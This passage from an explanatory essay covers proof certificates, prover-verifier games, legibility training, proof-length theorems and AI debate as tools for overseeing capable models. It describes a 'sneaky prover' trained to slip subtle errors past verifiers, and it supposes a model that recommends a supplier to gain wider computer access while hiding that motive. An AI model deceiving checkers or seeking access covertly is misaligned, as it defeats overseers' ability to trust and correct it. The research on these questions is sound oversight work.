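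The groups are interchangeable, so Heule and colleagues could assume that 2,520 was in the first group. They then split the problem into a million cases and solved them in about two days on 800 processor cores. Each case produced its own certificate, and another certificate showed that the cases covered every possibility. The certificates came to almost 200 terabytes, which was too much to share, so they instead published a 68-gigabyte description of the cases, from which anyone with about 13,000 processor-hours could regenerate the certificates.

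They had used an unverified checker. Later in 2016, Cruz-Filipe and colleagues regenerated the certificates, added hints, and checked all million cases with a program they had proved correct in Coq. The GRIT format couldn't express the simplifications made before the search, but the later LRAT format could, and the verified LRAT checker in Coq confirmed them in under nine minutes.

### Schur number five

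Another such problem is to find how far someone can count while giving each number one of a fixed set of colours, without *a*, *b* and *a* + *b* ever all having the same colour (*a* and *b* may be equal). With two colours the answer is 4, and the proof is short. If 1 is red, then 2 must be blue because 1 + 1 = 2. Then 4 must be red because 2 + 2 = 4, and 3 must be blue because 1 + 3 = 4. Now 5 can't be red, because 1 + 4 = 5, and it can't be blue, because 2 + 3 = 5.

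*Schur Number Five* (Heule, 2017) proved that the answer for five colours is 160, about a century after Issai Schur first studied the problem. A computer can find a valid colouring of the numbers up to 160 in less than a minute. Showing that none exists for 161 took over 14 years of processor time, spread over thousands of processors, and produced a certificate of more than two petabytes (a petabyte is 1,000 terabytes). Heule checked the certificate with a program verified in the theorem prover ACL2.

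| | Pythagorean triples | Schur number five |
|---|---|---|
| Original search | About 4 processor-years | About 14 processor-years |
| Certificate with hints | 389 terabytes | 2,180 terabytes, compressed |
| Adding the hints | 2.4 processor-years | 20.5 processor-years |
| Checking with a verified program | 7.1 processor-years | 15.6 processor-years |

In both cases the verified check took longer than the original search, so these certificates made checking simpler but not faster. Cole's factors, by contrast, took far less time to check than to find. Newer tools have reduced the checking time. Szeider (2026), in *Streaming LRAT Certificates into Lean Theorems*, reports a similar colouring problem that took 4,045 processor-hours to solve and 1,087 to check in Lean.

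The certificate for a positive answer can still be short. A variant of Schur's problem ignores sums such as 1 + 1 = 2, in which a number is added to itself. Mathematicians had conjectured since the 1950s that, in this variant, five colours can cover the numbers up to 196 and no further. *FunSearch and Structured SAT Search for Weak Schur Partitions* (2026) disproves this with five lists, one for each colour, that cover the numbers up to 207. A person could check the 10,609 relevant sums in about 30 hours at ten seconds each. Showing that 207 is the limit, if it is, would require a certificate for a negative answer, proving that no five lists can cover the numbers up to 208.

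### What has to be small

These results need a small checker and a simple rule for each step, but the certificate can be long. The search for Schur number five added 11 trillion clauses in its main phase. A person reading one clause a second would need about 350,000 years to read them all. By contrast, the verified check of the Pythagorean triples certificates never used more than 67 megabytes of memory, because the program read them a piece at a time.

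A limit on total length could make checking harder. Adding hints to the Pythagorean triples certificates more than doubled their size, from 175 to 389 terabytes, but the hints allowed such a simple program to check them. A solver that had to save space would leave out the hints first.

Certificates could also help with low-bandwidth oracles, which can't send a dangerous message but can still give a false "yes". If a verified program reads the certificate and reports only whether it is valid, the operators get a one-bit answer they can rely on, and the oracle has no chance to persuade them of anything.

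Proof certificates are also useful in security, where engineers use solvers to show that no attack on a system exists, within the limits of their model of it. If a solver reports an attack, the engineers can test it, but if it reports only that none exists, they have nothing to inspect. Philipp found that two widely used solvers sometimes wrongly reported that a problem had no solution. AI agents wrote all the code and proofs for Philipp's checkers, and a person reviewed only the specifications.

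People may not keep very large certificates. Szeider found in August 2026 that the link to the 68-gigabyte Pythagorean triples file no longer worked. Szeider's own tool checks a certificate as the solver produces it, so nobody has to store it. But anyone who wants to check the result again has to repeat the search.

### What a certificate leaves out

Heule and colleagues describe proofs from SAT solvers as, from a human point of view, "a giant heap of random information". They could explain the last step of their own result. Every valid division of the numbers up to 7,824 that puts 2,520 in the first group also puts 5,180 and 5,865 there, and puts 625 and 7,800 in the second. But 5,180² + 5,865² and 625² + 7,800² both equal 7,825², so 7,825 can't go in either group. The only known explanation for why those four numbers have to be where they are is the computation. Heule and colleagues ask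 whether a proof that people can read exists, or whether the enormous list of cases is the best there is.

A certificate also can't show that the formula expresses the original question. Cruz-Filipe and colleagues make their result on the Pythagorean triples conditional on the encoding being correct. The program that wrote that formula has 19 lines, and the one for Schur number five has about a dozen, so people can check them by reading. Larger systems leave more room for mistakes. Philipp describes a solver called Sundance that ignored some of the commands in its input and produced a valid proof about a different problem. A verified checker correctly accepted the proof, because it could not detect that the user had asked something else.

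One precaution against encoding mistakes is to write the encoding program twice. *Erdős-Gyárfás Balanced Five-Colorings* (2026) uses an independent second encoder to rebuild parts of the formula from their definitions. An encoding can also be proved correct if somebody has already stated the original question formally, although according to *The Cardinality of Identifying Code Sets for Soccer Ball Graph* (2024), the correctness of an encoding is "impossible to formally guarantee". Szeider writes the question and the encoding in Lean and proves there that if the formula has no solution, the mathematical claim is true. A mistake in the encoding then makes the proof fail, so people have to read only the formal statement, not the formula or the certificate.

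## The case for reasoning freely and then writing for a weaker reader

When formal proofs and certificates aren't available, a person or a weaker model has to check an argument in ordinary language. A length limit is one way to keep such arguments manageable. Another is to let the model reason for as long as it needs but train it to write an argument that a weaker reader can check. Supporters of this approach reward the model directly for legibility, meaning how reliably the reader can tell whether an output is correct.

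Even a very short proof can be hard to follow. *Tandem Training for Language Models* (West, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model proving that the first *n* whole numbers add up to *n*(*n* + 1)/2. The model could start by defining a generating function, *A*(*x*) = *x* + 2*x*² + 3*x*³ + …, which is a correct way to start but hard for many people to follow. Or it could use induction, which means checking the formula for *n* = 1 and showing that if it holds for one number, it holds for the next. Both proofs fit on a page, so a page limit wouldn't favour the clearer one.

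### A helpful prover, a sneaky prover and a small verifier

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to write legibly by having them play a game adapted from a 2021 proposal by Cem Anil and others.

The game has a verifier, a helpful prover and a sneaky prover. The verifier is a much smaller model that reads a problem and a solution and scores how likely the solution is to be correct. The helpful prover earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and the sneaky prover earns reward for wrong solutions that convince it. The two provers are a single model with different instructions. In the sneaky role, the model is told to include a subtle flaw that changes the answer.

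The small verifier stands in for a person. It can check simple steps but makes mistakes on complicated ones. The sneaky prover earns reward by exploiting those mistakes, so the next verifier learns to give low scores to writing in which errors are hard to spot. The helpful prover then earns more reward by writing so that any error would be easy to spot.

In each round of training, the researchers first train a new verifier to score correct solutions from earlier provers higher than incorrect ones. They then train the provers against that verifier. The next round starts again from the original models, but the verifier's training data now includes the newest provers' solutions.

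Suppose the helpful prover writes four solutions to a problem, and the verifier scores them 3, 2, 0 and −1. The average is 1, so the scores relative to it are 2, 1, −1 and −2. Each above-average solution earns its relative score if it is correct and loses the same amount if it is wrong. The other two earn −1 whether or not they are correct. For the sneaky prover, an above-average solution earns its relative score if it is wrong and loses that amount if it is correct.

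Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put the correctness of the answer ahead of how convincing the solution was, but the training went less well. They suspect that the helpful and sneaky provers developed different writing styles. If nearly all the correct solutions are in one style, a verifier can get good scores by recognising the style, without learning to find errors.

### What the game guarantees in theory

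Kirchner and colleagues analyse an idealised version of the game, in which the verifier first commits to a way of scoring solutions and the provers then choose the solutions that earn them the most. The game is at a Stackelberg equilibrium if the verifier couldn't do better by committing to a different scoring method. They prove that such an equilibrium exists exactly when checking is complete (the helpful prover is always right and always convinces the verifier) and sound (the verifier rejects every wrong solution).

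If the verifier gave some wrong solution a score above zero, the sneaky prover could get a higher reward by submitting it. The verifier would then do worse than a verifier that rejected that solution, so the game would not be at an equilibrium.

The proof assumes that the provers can write any text and always find their best reply. Real models can't, and nothing guarantees that training them will lead to an equilibrium. The theorem is therefore a reason to think the game has the right goal, but only experiments can show how close training gets to it.

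### Grade-school problems and 45 seconds to check them

The experiments used models from the GPT-4 family and arithmetic word problems for schoolchildren. As a baseline, Kirchner and colleagues trained a model only to get the right answer. Its solutions grew longer because it solved each problem in several ways, and later they became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still correct. After about 8,000 training steps, the model's accuracy dropped sharply because its solutions had reached the maximum length the system allowed. This accidental limit cut solutions off before it made them any clearer.

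In the main human trial, 75 people had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was valid, without a calculator or scratch paper. Half of the solutions were correct, so guessing would have been right about half the time. The researchers excluded four people who did no better than chance, which left 15,983 judgements.

As the baseline model's training went on, people judged its solutions more slowly and less accurately. They judged the helpful prover's solutions more quickly and accurately in later rounds of the game, and by the end they did about as well as on solutions from the starting model, which had learned from mathematics written by people. The helpful prover solved many more problems than the starting model but fewer than the baseline. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the figures at 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for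 the baseline, so the legibility tax was about 20 percentage points.

The 45-second time limit makes the human results harder to interpret. People may misjudge a solution because they didn't have time to finish reading it, even if every step is clear. A length limit alone might therefore have prevented some of the decline, but Kirchner and colleagues didn't test one.

The game worked when the verifier was much smaller than the prover, having taken between about a thousandth and a sixtieth as much computing to train. With a ten-thousandth as much, the game's training became unstable, and the provers wrote poor solutions that were hard to read. With a verifier as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read, and the verifier didn't get better at resisting the sneaky prover. This may be because a sneaky prover can predict the mistakes of a verifier very similar to itself.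 Kirchner and colleagues caution that different training settings might have made the game work in these cases.

### Wrong solutions that became harder to spot

The game also produces a model that is good at writing misleading solutions. In an early round, a wrong solution to a problem about selling lemonade digressed to the seller's relatives. A later one was for a problem about two people splitting the cost of painting 1,150 square feet, when a gallon of paint covers 400 square feet and costs $50. Its only mistake was to give 1,150/400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875. It therefore rounded up to 4 gallons instead of 3, and concluded that each person pays $100 instead of $75.

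The verifiers improved too. After the first round, none of the attacks that Kirchner and colleagues tried could fool a verifier a hundredth of the prover's size within 8,000 training steps. A verifier a thousandth of the prover's size remained vulnerable until the fourth round.

There is less evidence about how well people resist the sneaky prover's solutions. It comes from an earlier pilot in which ten people had a minute to judge each solution, and their accuracy on the sneaky prover's solutions fell over the rounds. But everyone saw the earliest rounds first, over a month, so they may have become tired or learned from practice. Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot potentially flawed, though they report the fall as a finding in their abstract. The main trial mixed solutions from different rounds, but it included only those from the helpful prover and the baseline and starting models,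 so it can't show whether people got better at resisting deliberate deception.

### A solver and a separate translator

Kirchner and colleagues suggested that they might have overestimated how much accuracy a model loses when it is trained to write clearly. Their prover had to find the answer and explain it in the same text, so training it to be clear may have interfered with its reasoning. They proposed letting one model reason freely and training a second to turn the result into a readable argument.

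Kim and Lee tried this by training a solver to get correct answers and then keeping it fixed. A translator rewrites each of the solver's solutions. In its faithful role, it must keep the solver's final answer and convince a small verifier. In its sneaky role, it is given the correct answer and must argue for a different one. They prove a similar theorem for this game. At equilibrium, the faithful translator always keeps the solver's answer, and the verifier accepts its translations of correct answers and rejects every wrong solution.

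On 1,024 test problems, their results were:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Base model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained only for correct answers | 57.0% |
| Solver with a translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The tax seems to have disappeared, but the translator's accuracy was bound to be almost the same as the solver's. Kim and Lee gave it the solver's final answer and told it to end with that answer, which it did 99.8% of the time. It matters more whether the translations are easier to check, and Kim and Lee didn't run a human trial to test this. They report that the translations generally became shorter and more structured.

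One of their examples shows how that can go wrong. A library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the question is how many it lent in total. The solver calculated 3 × 42 = 126 and then 42 + 126 = 168. After eight rounds of training, the faithful translator's version was much shorter, but it left out the addition and went straight from 126 to the answer, 168. The sneaky translator's version also left out the addition, but gave the answer as 126. A reader has to do the addition to know which answer is right. That is easy here, but in a long argument the missing step could be the hard one.

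The comparison with the ordinary game also has a confound, which Kim and Lee point out. Their ordinary prover had no chance to reason before writing its proof. With a private scratchpad, a single model might have done much better. That result would still support reasoning freely before writing, but it would weaken the case for a separate translator.

The solver was also wrong on 43% of the problems, and a faithful translator has to argue for the solver's answer even when it is wrong. In training, Kim and Lee penalise translations that make wrong answers especially convincing. Ideally, the translation would make the solver's mistake easier to see.

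These experiments used small models. The solver and translator were versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, and the verifier had 1.5 billion. Current models can solve nearly all grade-school problems, so neither experiment provides much evidence about the tax on problems that are difficult for them.

### Training with a weaker partner

West and colleagues train models to write legibly without using a verifier to judge their explanations. A strong model and a weaker one take turns at random to write each solution. They earn a reward only if the final answer is correct, so the strong model has to write text that the weaker one can continue. In one test, the strong model had learned a special notation for arithmetic that the weaker one didn't use. The share of the strong model's solutions that used the notation fell from 99% to 0% within 20 updates, and the strong model remained more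 accurate than the weaker one.

In *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Jiao, Singhal and colleagues, 2026), the strong model starts as a copy of the weaker one and learns competition mathematics. Working alone, it solved 54.9% of the problems in at least one of four attempts, compared with 55.6% after ordinary training, a difference well within the margin of error. When the weaker model took over every other step, the strong model kept 99.8% of its score, compared with 94.3% after ordinary training. The weaker model could also predict the strong model's reasoning slightly better, word by word.

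Ordinary training also led to more headings and bold labels, while training with a partner led to more phrases that connect one step to the next. Stopping ordinary training early also made the reasoning more predictable, but lowered accuracy by about two percentage points.

These results are encouraging, but continuing an argument isn't the same as checking it. Jiao and colleagues point out that the pair may succeed because the weaker model corrects errors or works partly on its own, without understanding what the stronger model wrote. The two models also began as identical copies, so they have far more in common than either has with a human reader.

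A third approach is to add a reward for reasoning that contains enough information to reach the answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) measures this by deleting the answer from a model's reasoning and giving the rest to another model, once with the question and once without. If the second model gives the same answer both times, the reasoning counts as sufficient. When training rewarded only correct answers, sufficiency fell on 17 of 40 tasks. Adding a reward for sufficiency raised it without lowering accuracy. However, the model that read the reasoning was stronger than the one that wrote it, so this is weak evidence about whether a weaker reader could follow the reasoning.

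The measurements so far don't agree on how large the tax is, partly because they test different things:

| Experiment | Accuracy without training for legibility | Accuracy with it | Evidence that the output is easier to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirchner and colleagues | About 80% | About 60% | People with 45 seconds judged it more accurately |
| Kim and Lee, one prover | 57.0% | 22.3% | No human trial |
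| Kim and Lee, solver and translator | 57.0% | 56.9% | No human trial |
| Jiao and colleagues, four attempts | 55.6% | 54.9% | A weaker model could continue and predict it better |

The only experiment that tested legibility with people also found a large loss of accuracy. The other experiments don't rule out that a model can avoid this loss by becoming legible only to other models, or by not becoming much more legible at all.

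### Shorter reasoning was often less useful to weaker models

In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) found that shorter outputs tended to be less legible. They collected about 84,000 pieces of reasoning from 12 models, showed weaker models the beginning of each one, and measured how often the weaker models then reached the correct answer. Their finding suggests that overseers can't just set a length limit instead of training for legibility.

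Longer reasoning tended to be more useful to weaker models. Gemma-3-12B wrote an average of 686 tokens and ranked seventh of the 12 models for usefulness, whereas OpenReasoning-32B averaged 5,716 and ranked second. GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate model, wrote fairly concisely and ranked eleventh. More accurate models tended to be less useful to weaker ones, though the correlation was weak (−0.39).

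In mathematics, weak models were also better at judging whether reasoning was correct when it came from a model that ranked high on usefulness. In graduate-level science, this relationship disappeared once Roytburg and colleagues took length into account, perhaps because the weak models didn't know the relevant facts. An explanation can supply missing steps, but a reader without the background knowledge may be unable to tell whether its facts are true.

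These correlations between existing models are a good reason not to use length as a measure of legibility. But they don't show that making a particular argument longer would help, and nobody had trained the models to be both brief and clear.

### Whether the argument has to show how the answer was found

Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if it has the same final answer as the original. They also instruct the translator to keep the same reasoning, but the reward doesn't depend on this. The translator could therefore give a completely different argument for the answer, much as the Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations differed from the written one.

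For a mathematical claim, this doesn't matter as long as the new argument is valid. Cole's audience didn't need to know how he found his factors. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) apply the same idea to people who question a model about its answer. They argue that a person can decide whether to accept a claim by checking its content, without knowing how the model reached it.

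For example, a model might claim that multiplying two large tables of numbers, *A* and *B*, gives a third table, *C*. To test this, a person picks a random column *r* of zeros and ones, works out *A*(*Br*) and *Cr*, and compares them. If *C* is wrong, the two results will differ at least half the time. A wrong *C* therefore has at most a 1 in 32 chance of passing five tests, however the model produced it.

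People make mistakes, so more tests aren't always better. If someone wrongly fails a correct *C* in 2% of tests, a correct *C* has only about a 90% chance of passing five tests. Some claims are much harder to test this way. If a conference schedule has to meet 100 requirements and breaks only one, checking one requirement at random will find the problem 1% of the time. Zhang and colleagues work out when a series of small checks can keep both wrongful failures and missed problems rare, but they have tested their method only with models in place of people, with mixed results.

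How a model reached its answer matters more when an overseer wants to know its intentions. Suppose a model recommends a software supplier because that supplier's product would give the model access to more of the company's computers. A translator could defend the recommendation on price and quality, and a reader could confirm that every statement was true without learning the real reason. To find it, the overseer would need the original reasoning or other evidence of what the model was trying to do.

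Even the original reasoning may not be enough. Yu and colleagues cut off their models' reasoning at different points to see how much the answer depended on the rest. After training for correct answers, this dependence had fallen on 19 of the 40 tasks, and on 18 it was close to zero. In those cases the model had effectively settled on its answer before it wrote any reasoning. The original may also be hard to read. Jiao and colleagues cite GPT-6 Astra, which used its own algebraic shorthand to plan its moves in a set of puzzle games.

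A separate translator still has an advantage. Kirchner and colleagues warn that training a model's chain of thought to look good could teach the model to hide its intentions. If the developer trains only the translator for legibility, overseers can check the translation for errors and search the original for signs of bad intent. But they would then have two texts to examine, and the original could be very long unless the developer also limited the reasoning.

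### Where the correct answers would come from

Both prover-verifier games require problems with known answers to determine which solutions to reward. These are easy to find in grade-school material, but an overseer who already has the answer has little use for an argument. The method is therefore useful only if models that learn to write clearly on these problems also do so on problems without known answers. Kirchner and colleagues think that training on many different subjects might achieve this, but they trained on only one set of problems and didn't test the idea.

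The researchers did try rewarding a prover only for convincing the verifier, whether or not its answer was correct. Over several rounds, this made the verifiers somewhat harder to fool. But in the same flawed pilot, people did not get significantly better at judging the solutions. Training the verifier also still required correct answers.

Proof assistants could supply correct answers for much harder problems. Once a kernel has accepted a proof, developers know that the theorem is true and could train a model to explain it. But knowing that a theorem is true isn't enough to tell a good explanation from a bad one. The library translation would have earned full credit for its correct answer, even though it left out the last step. Developers would also need to reward the individual steps, so somebody or something would have to check them.

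For a business plan or an assessment of whether an AI system is safe, the "correct" answers would often have to come from human judgement. Bowkis and colleagues fear that those judgements are systematically wrong. If they are, training on them would reward a model for arguments that contain the same mistakes, and clear writing could make those mistakes more convincing.

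## Can every hard result be argued briefly? Theorems on proof length

Training a model to write for a weaker reader can work only if an argument exists that such a reader could get through. Logicians proved in the 1930s that some theorems have no such argument. It is much harder to say whether the results people want from AI are among them, because logicians built most of the known examples for the purpose.

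### No program can predict how long a proof must be

For any fixed limit on proof length, such as a million symbols, infinitely many theorems have no proof that short. *Long and short proofs* points out that this is because a theory can have infinitely many theorems, while a finite alphabet allows only finitely many texts below the limit. This isn't very informative, though, because all but finitely many of those theorems take more than a million symbols just to state.

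A fairer limit would grow with the length of the statement. Suppose a program could calculate a limit *f*(*n*) such that every provable statement of *n* symbols has a proof of at most *f*(*n*) symbols. A computer could then test whether any statement is provable by checking every text up to that length. If none of them proves the statement, it has no proof. But Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide this for every statement of predicate logic, the language of "and", "not", "for all" and "there exists". So no program can calculate such a limit. Carbone and Semmes, in *Making proofs without Modus Ponens*, conclude that the necessary length grows faster than any function a program could compute.

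An overseer might therefore allow proofs a thousand times as long as the statement, or 2^*n* symbols long, and infinitely many theorems would still not fit. (If only finitely many didn't fit, somebody could add them to the program as a list of exceptions.)

### Stronger assumptions and shorter proofs

The length of a proof also depends on what it may assume. An example is the statement "This statement has no proof in ordinary arithmetic with fewer than a googolplex symbols," where a googolplex is 1 followed by 10^100 zeros. If the statement had such a proof, it would be false, and arithmetic would have proved a falsehood. So if arithmetic proves only truths, the statement is true. It is also provable in arithmetic, since checking every text with fewer than a googolplex symbols is a finite calculation. But because the statement is true, every proof of it in arithmetic has at least a googolplex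 symbols. If a proof may also assume that arithmetic proves only truths, the few sentences above are enough.

Kurt Gödel announced a general theorem about proof length in 1936. It compares a series of systems of arithmetic. The first deals only with numbers, the second also deals with sets of numbers, the third adds sets of those sets, and so on. Buss's *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs* states the theorem as follows. Each system can prove a list of statements that the next system can prove in at most *k* steps each, for some fixed *k*. In the original system, no fixed number of steps is enough for every statement on the list.

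A prover can sometimes meet a length limit by assuming more. The verifier then has less to read but must accept a stronger assumption, so a length limit is of little use unless it also specifies what the argument may assume.

### What lemmas save

A lemma is a result that is proved once and can then be used repeatedly in a larger proof. Gerhard Gentzen proved in 1935 that proofs in predicate logic can do without lemmas. Every formula in a lemma-free proof is built from parts of the final statement, so the reader meets no new ideas. Such a proof is simple in that way, but it can be enormously longer than one that uses lemmas.

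Suppose that 0 has some property, and that whenever *x* has it, so does *x* + 1. Proving directly that 1,048,576 has the property takes 1,048,576 steps. A prover can instead use the rule twice to prove a lemma that whenever *x* has the property, so does *x* + 2. Using that lemma twice proves a second lemma, which leads from *x* to *x* + 4. If each new lemma uses the previous one twice, the twentieth leads from *x* to *x* + 1,048,576. Each lemma takes two steps, so the whole proof takes about 40 steps instead of more than a million.

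More abstract lemmas save much more. In 1979 Richard Statman and Vladimir Orevkov independently found families of theorems that have short proofs with lemmas, but whose shortest proofs without lemmas grow like a tower of exponentials. A tower of four 2s, 2^(2^(2^2)), is 65,536, and a tower of five has 19,729 digits. *The Lengths of Proofs* (Pudlak, 1998) explains that no fixed number of exponentials can bound the increase, because the tower gets taller as the theorems get longer. Ordinary mathematics also depends heavily on such savings. In *Compression Is All You Need*, Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026) calculated that one entry in Mathlib would expand to about 10^104 basic terms without its definitions and lemmas.

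A limit on new concepts can therefore conflict with a limit on length. Forbidding new lemmas to spare the reader may make the argument impossibly long, while an overseer who caps the length gives the prover a reason to use more lemmas or more abstract ones.

### The pigeonhole principle

If 11 pigeons sit in 10 holes, at least two must share a hole. Stating this for a SAT solver takes 11 clauses requiring each pigeon to be in some hole and 550 clauses forbidding any two to share one. A person can see by counting that the clauses can't all hold.

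Resolution is a simple proof system that can only combine clauses, such as deriving "*b* or *c*" from "*a* or *b*" and "not *a* or *c*". In 1985 Armin Haken showed that resolution proofs of the pigeonhole principle grow exponentially with the number of holes. But Carbone and Semmes note that a system that allows lemmas has proofs whose length is at most a fixed power of that number. DRAT certificates can also avoid the exponential growth, because they can add clauses that don't follow from the earlier ones.

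Haken's theorem is about resolution, a weak proof system that nobody would use to explain the pigeonhole principle to a colleague. Pudlak wrote that ideally logicians would show that a theorem like the four colour theorem has no short proof from the usual axioms of mathematics. In 1998 that seemed "a very distant goal". At the time, logicians could prove such bounds only for artificial statements, or for natural ones in very weak systems.

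### Claims with short evidence

Computer scientists study a similar question about how quickly evidence can be checked. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. "Is this number composite?" is in NP because the number's factors are evidence for a "yes". "Can these guests sit at three tables so that no two who have quarrelled share a table?" is also in NP, because a seating plan is the evidence.

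With two tables, every "no" also has short evidence, namely a loop with an odd number of quarrels. With three tables, nobody knows of a kind of short evidence that exists for every "no". The class of questions for which every "no" has evidence that is quick to check is called coNP. Most computer scientists believe that NP and coNP are different. If they are, some impossible guest lists for three tables have no short evidence of any kind. Stephen Cook and Robert Reckhow proved in 1979 that some proof system has certificates of polynomial length for all unsatisfiable formulas if and only if NP equals coNP.

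Evidence of polynomial length can still be far too long for a person to read. If the evidence for a question of *n* symbols takes *n*³ symbols, a question of 1,000 symbols needs a billion symbols of evidence.

### Provers who may send only a few bits

Even evidence for a "yes" may be longer than an overseer wants. A seating plan for 200 guests at three tables takes about 317 bits to write down. A prover might need to send fewer bits if the host could ask questions and accept a small chance of error. Computer scientists call this an interactive proof.

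A prover can sometimes convince a verifier by sending one bit at a time. Suppose that a prover claims that two networks of points and lines are different, meaning that no relabelling of the points turns one into the other. The verifier secretly picks one of the networks, shuffles its labels, and asks the prover which one it was. If the networks are different, a sufficiently able prover can always tell. If they are the same, the prover can only guess, and is right half the time. The probability that a false claim survives 20 rounds is less than one in a million, and the prover sends only 20 bits.

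Oded Goldreich and Johan Håstad studied in 1998 what interactive proofs can establish when communication is limited. Goldreich, Vadhan and Wigderson restated and strengthened these results in *On Interactive Proofs with a Laconic Prover* (2002). In the table, *n* is the length of the question, *b* is the most bits the prover may send in total, and *m* is the number of messages the two sides exchange.

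| Kind of proof | What follows | Proved by |
|---|---|---|
| The verifier only sends the results of its coin tosses | A randomised program can answer the question without a prover, in time polynomial in 2^*b*, *m*^*m* and *n* | Goldreich and Håstad |
| The verifier may keep its coin tosses secret | The same, if the program also gets instant answers to NP questions | Goldreich and Håstad |
| The verifier always accepts true claims | Every false claim has a refutation that can be checked in time 2^*b* times a polynomial in *n* | Goldreich and colleagues |
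| The verifier may sometimes make either kind of mistake | Every false claim has an interactive refutation, in a number of messages proportional to *m* and time 2^*b* times a polynomial in *m*^*m* and *n* | Goldreich and colleagues |
| The prover sends a single bit | The provable claims are exactly those with "statistical zero-knowledge" proofs, from which the verifier learns almost nothing except that the claim is true | Goldreich and colleagues |

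In the last result, the verifier accepts true claims with probability at least *c* and false ones with probability at most *s*, where the constants *c* and *s* must satisfy 1 > *c*² > *s* > *c*/2 > 0.

The factor 2^*b* reflects the number of different things the prover could send. When *b* is small, a program can consider them all.

Suppose a prover could always convince the host that a three-table plan exists by sending only a few times log *n* bits. (For 200 guests, log₂ *n* is about 8.) By the third result, every guest list without a plan would then have a short refutation. Since three-table seating is one of the hardest problems in NP, NP would equal coNP. If the verifier may make mistakes and the number of messages is fixed, a series of classes that computer scientists believe to be different would be the same, which is nearly as surprising.

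This is good evidence that a prover can't, in general, shorten seating plans to a few bits. It's much weaker evidence that a prover can't halve them, because when *b* is a sizeable fraction of *n*, 2^*b* is so large that the theorems rule out little. They also apply to the hardest cases as questions get longer, not to any particular party of 200.

### Reading a few bits of a long proof

A proof can also stay long if the checker needs to read very little of it. In 1992 Sanjeev Arora and others proved the PCP ("probabilistically checkable proofs") theorem. They showed that a prover can write evidence for any NP claim so that a verifier who reads only a fixed number of randomly chosen bits will probably notice if the claim is false.

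This works because the prover must write the proof in a form that spreads every error widely. Suppose that two lists of a thousand numbers differ in one place. Comparing one random place has a one in a thousand chance of finding the difference. But each list determines a polynomial with a thousand coefficients, and two different such polynomials agree at no more than 999 points. If somebody writes out the values of both polynomials at 100,000 points, comparing one random point finds the difference more than 99% of the time.

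The encoded proof is longer than the original. Pudlak stresses that the theorem is about how proofs can be checked and gives no new information about their length. A person who reads a few bits of the encoded proof learns nothing about why the claim is true.

The prover doesn't even have to send the whole text. Joe Kilian showed in 1992 that it can send a short fingerprint of the encoded proof and then reveal only the places the verifier asks about. They exchange very few bits, even for the hardest problems in NP. This doesn't contradict the results on laconic provers, which cover provers of unlimited ability, because Kilian's method is safe only if the prover can't find two texts with the same fingerprint. That is a risky assumption to make about a system more capable than its overseers.

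These methods all require a precise rule for what counts as a correct step, but a person's judgement that a plan is sensible follows no such rule. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) observe in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* that applying the methods to such a judgement would essentially require somebody to "read the code" behind human judgement.

### Debate

A second prover can do some of what the special encoding does. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed that two AI systems argue for different answers in front of a human judge, with each rewarded for winning. Their central hypothesis is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

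They give the example of counting primes. Suppose Alice claims there are seven primes up to 16, when there are six. She has to say how many are in each half of the range, and Bob points to a half where her count is wrong.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | How Alice divides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 16 | 7 | 6 | 4 up to 8, and 3 from 9 |
| 9 to 16 | 3 | 2 | 1 up to 12, and 2 from 13 |
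| 13 to 16 | 2 | 1 | 1 up to 14, and 1 from 15 |
| 15 to 16 | 1 | 0 | 15 is prime, and 16 isn't |

The judge only has to check that 15 is 3 × 5. Sixteen numbers take four rounds, and a million take about 20, because 2^20 is 1,048,576. The same method works for a calculation with a million steps. Alice says what the computer's memory contains halfway through and at the end, Bob says which half contains a mistake, and after about 20 rounds they have narrowed their disagreement to a single step.

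In theory, if both sides of a debate play perfectly, a judge limited to polynomial time can settle any question in PSPACE. This class contains every question a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is whether the first player can force a win in a game of Go with a limited number of turns. A judge who reads one argument with no opponent to criticise it can settle only questions in NP.

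*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts the bits the judge has to read. If a circuit with *s* logic gates can compute the answer, log₂ *s* + 3 bits are enough. One debater, Alice, writes down the output of every gate, and the other, Bob, names one gate that she got wrong. For about a million gates, the judge reads 23 bits, 20 to identify the gate and three to check it. But Alice's text is as long as the whole calculation, so a limit on what she may write would rule out this method.

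Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which a classifier identified handwritten digits from only a few pixels. When two competing agents chose the pixels, its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. The agents couldn't lie about the pixels they revealed, whereas debaters who argue in words can lie.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

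The 20-round debate works only if Bob knows which half is wrong. Édouard Lucas had strong evidence that 2^67 − 1 was composite long before Cole found its factors. A composite number has a factor no greater than its square root, which in this case is about 12 billion. Suppose Alice had told Lucas that there was no factor below 6 billion and none between 6 and 12 billion, so the number was prime. Lucas would have known that one of these claims was false but not which one, and he would have faced the same problem each time Alice divided the range again.

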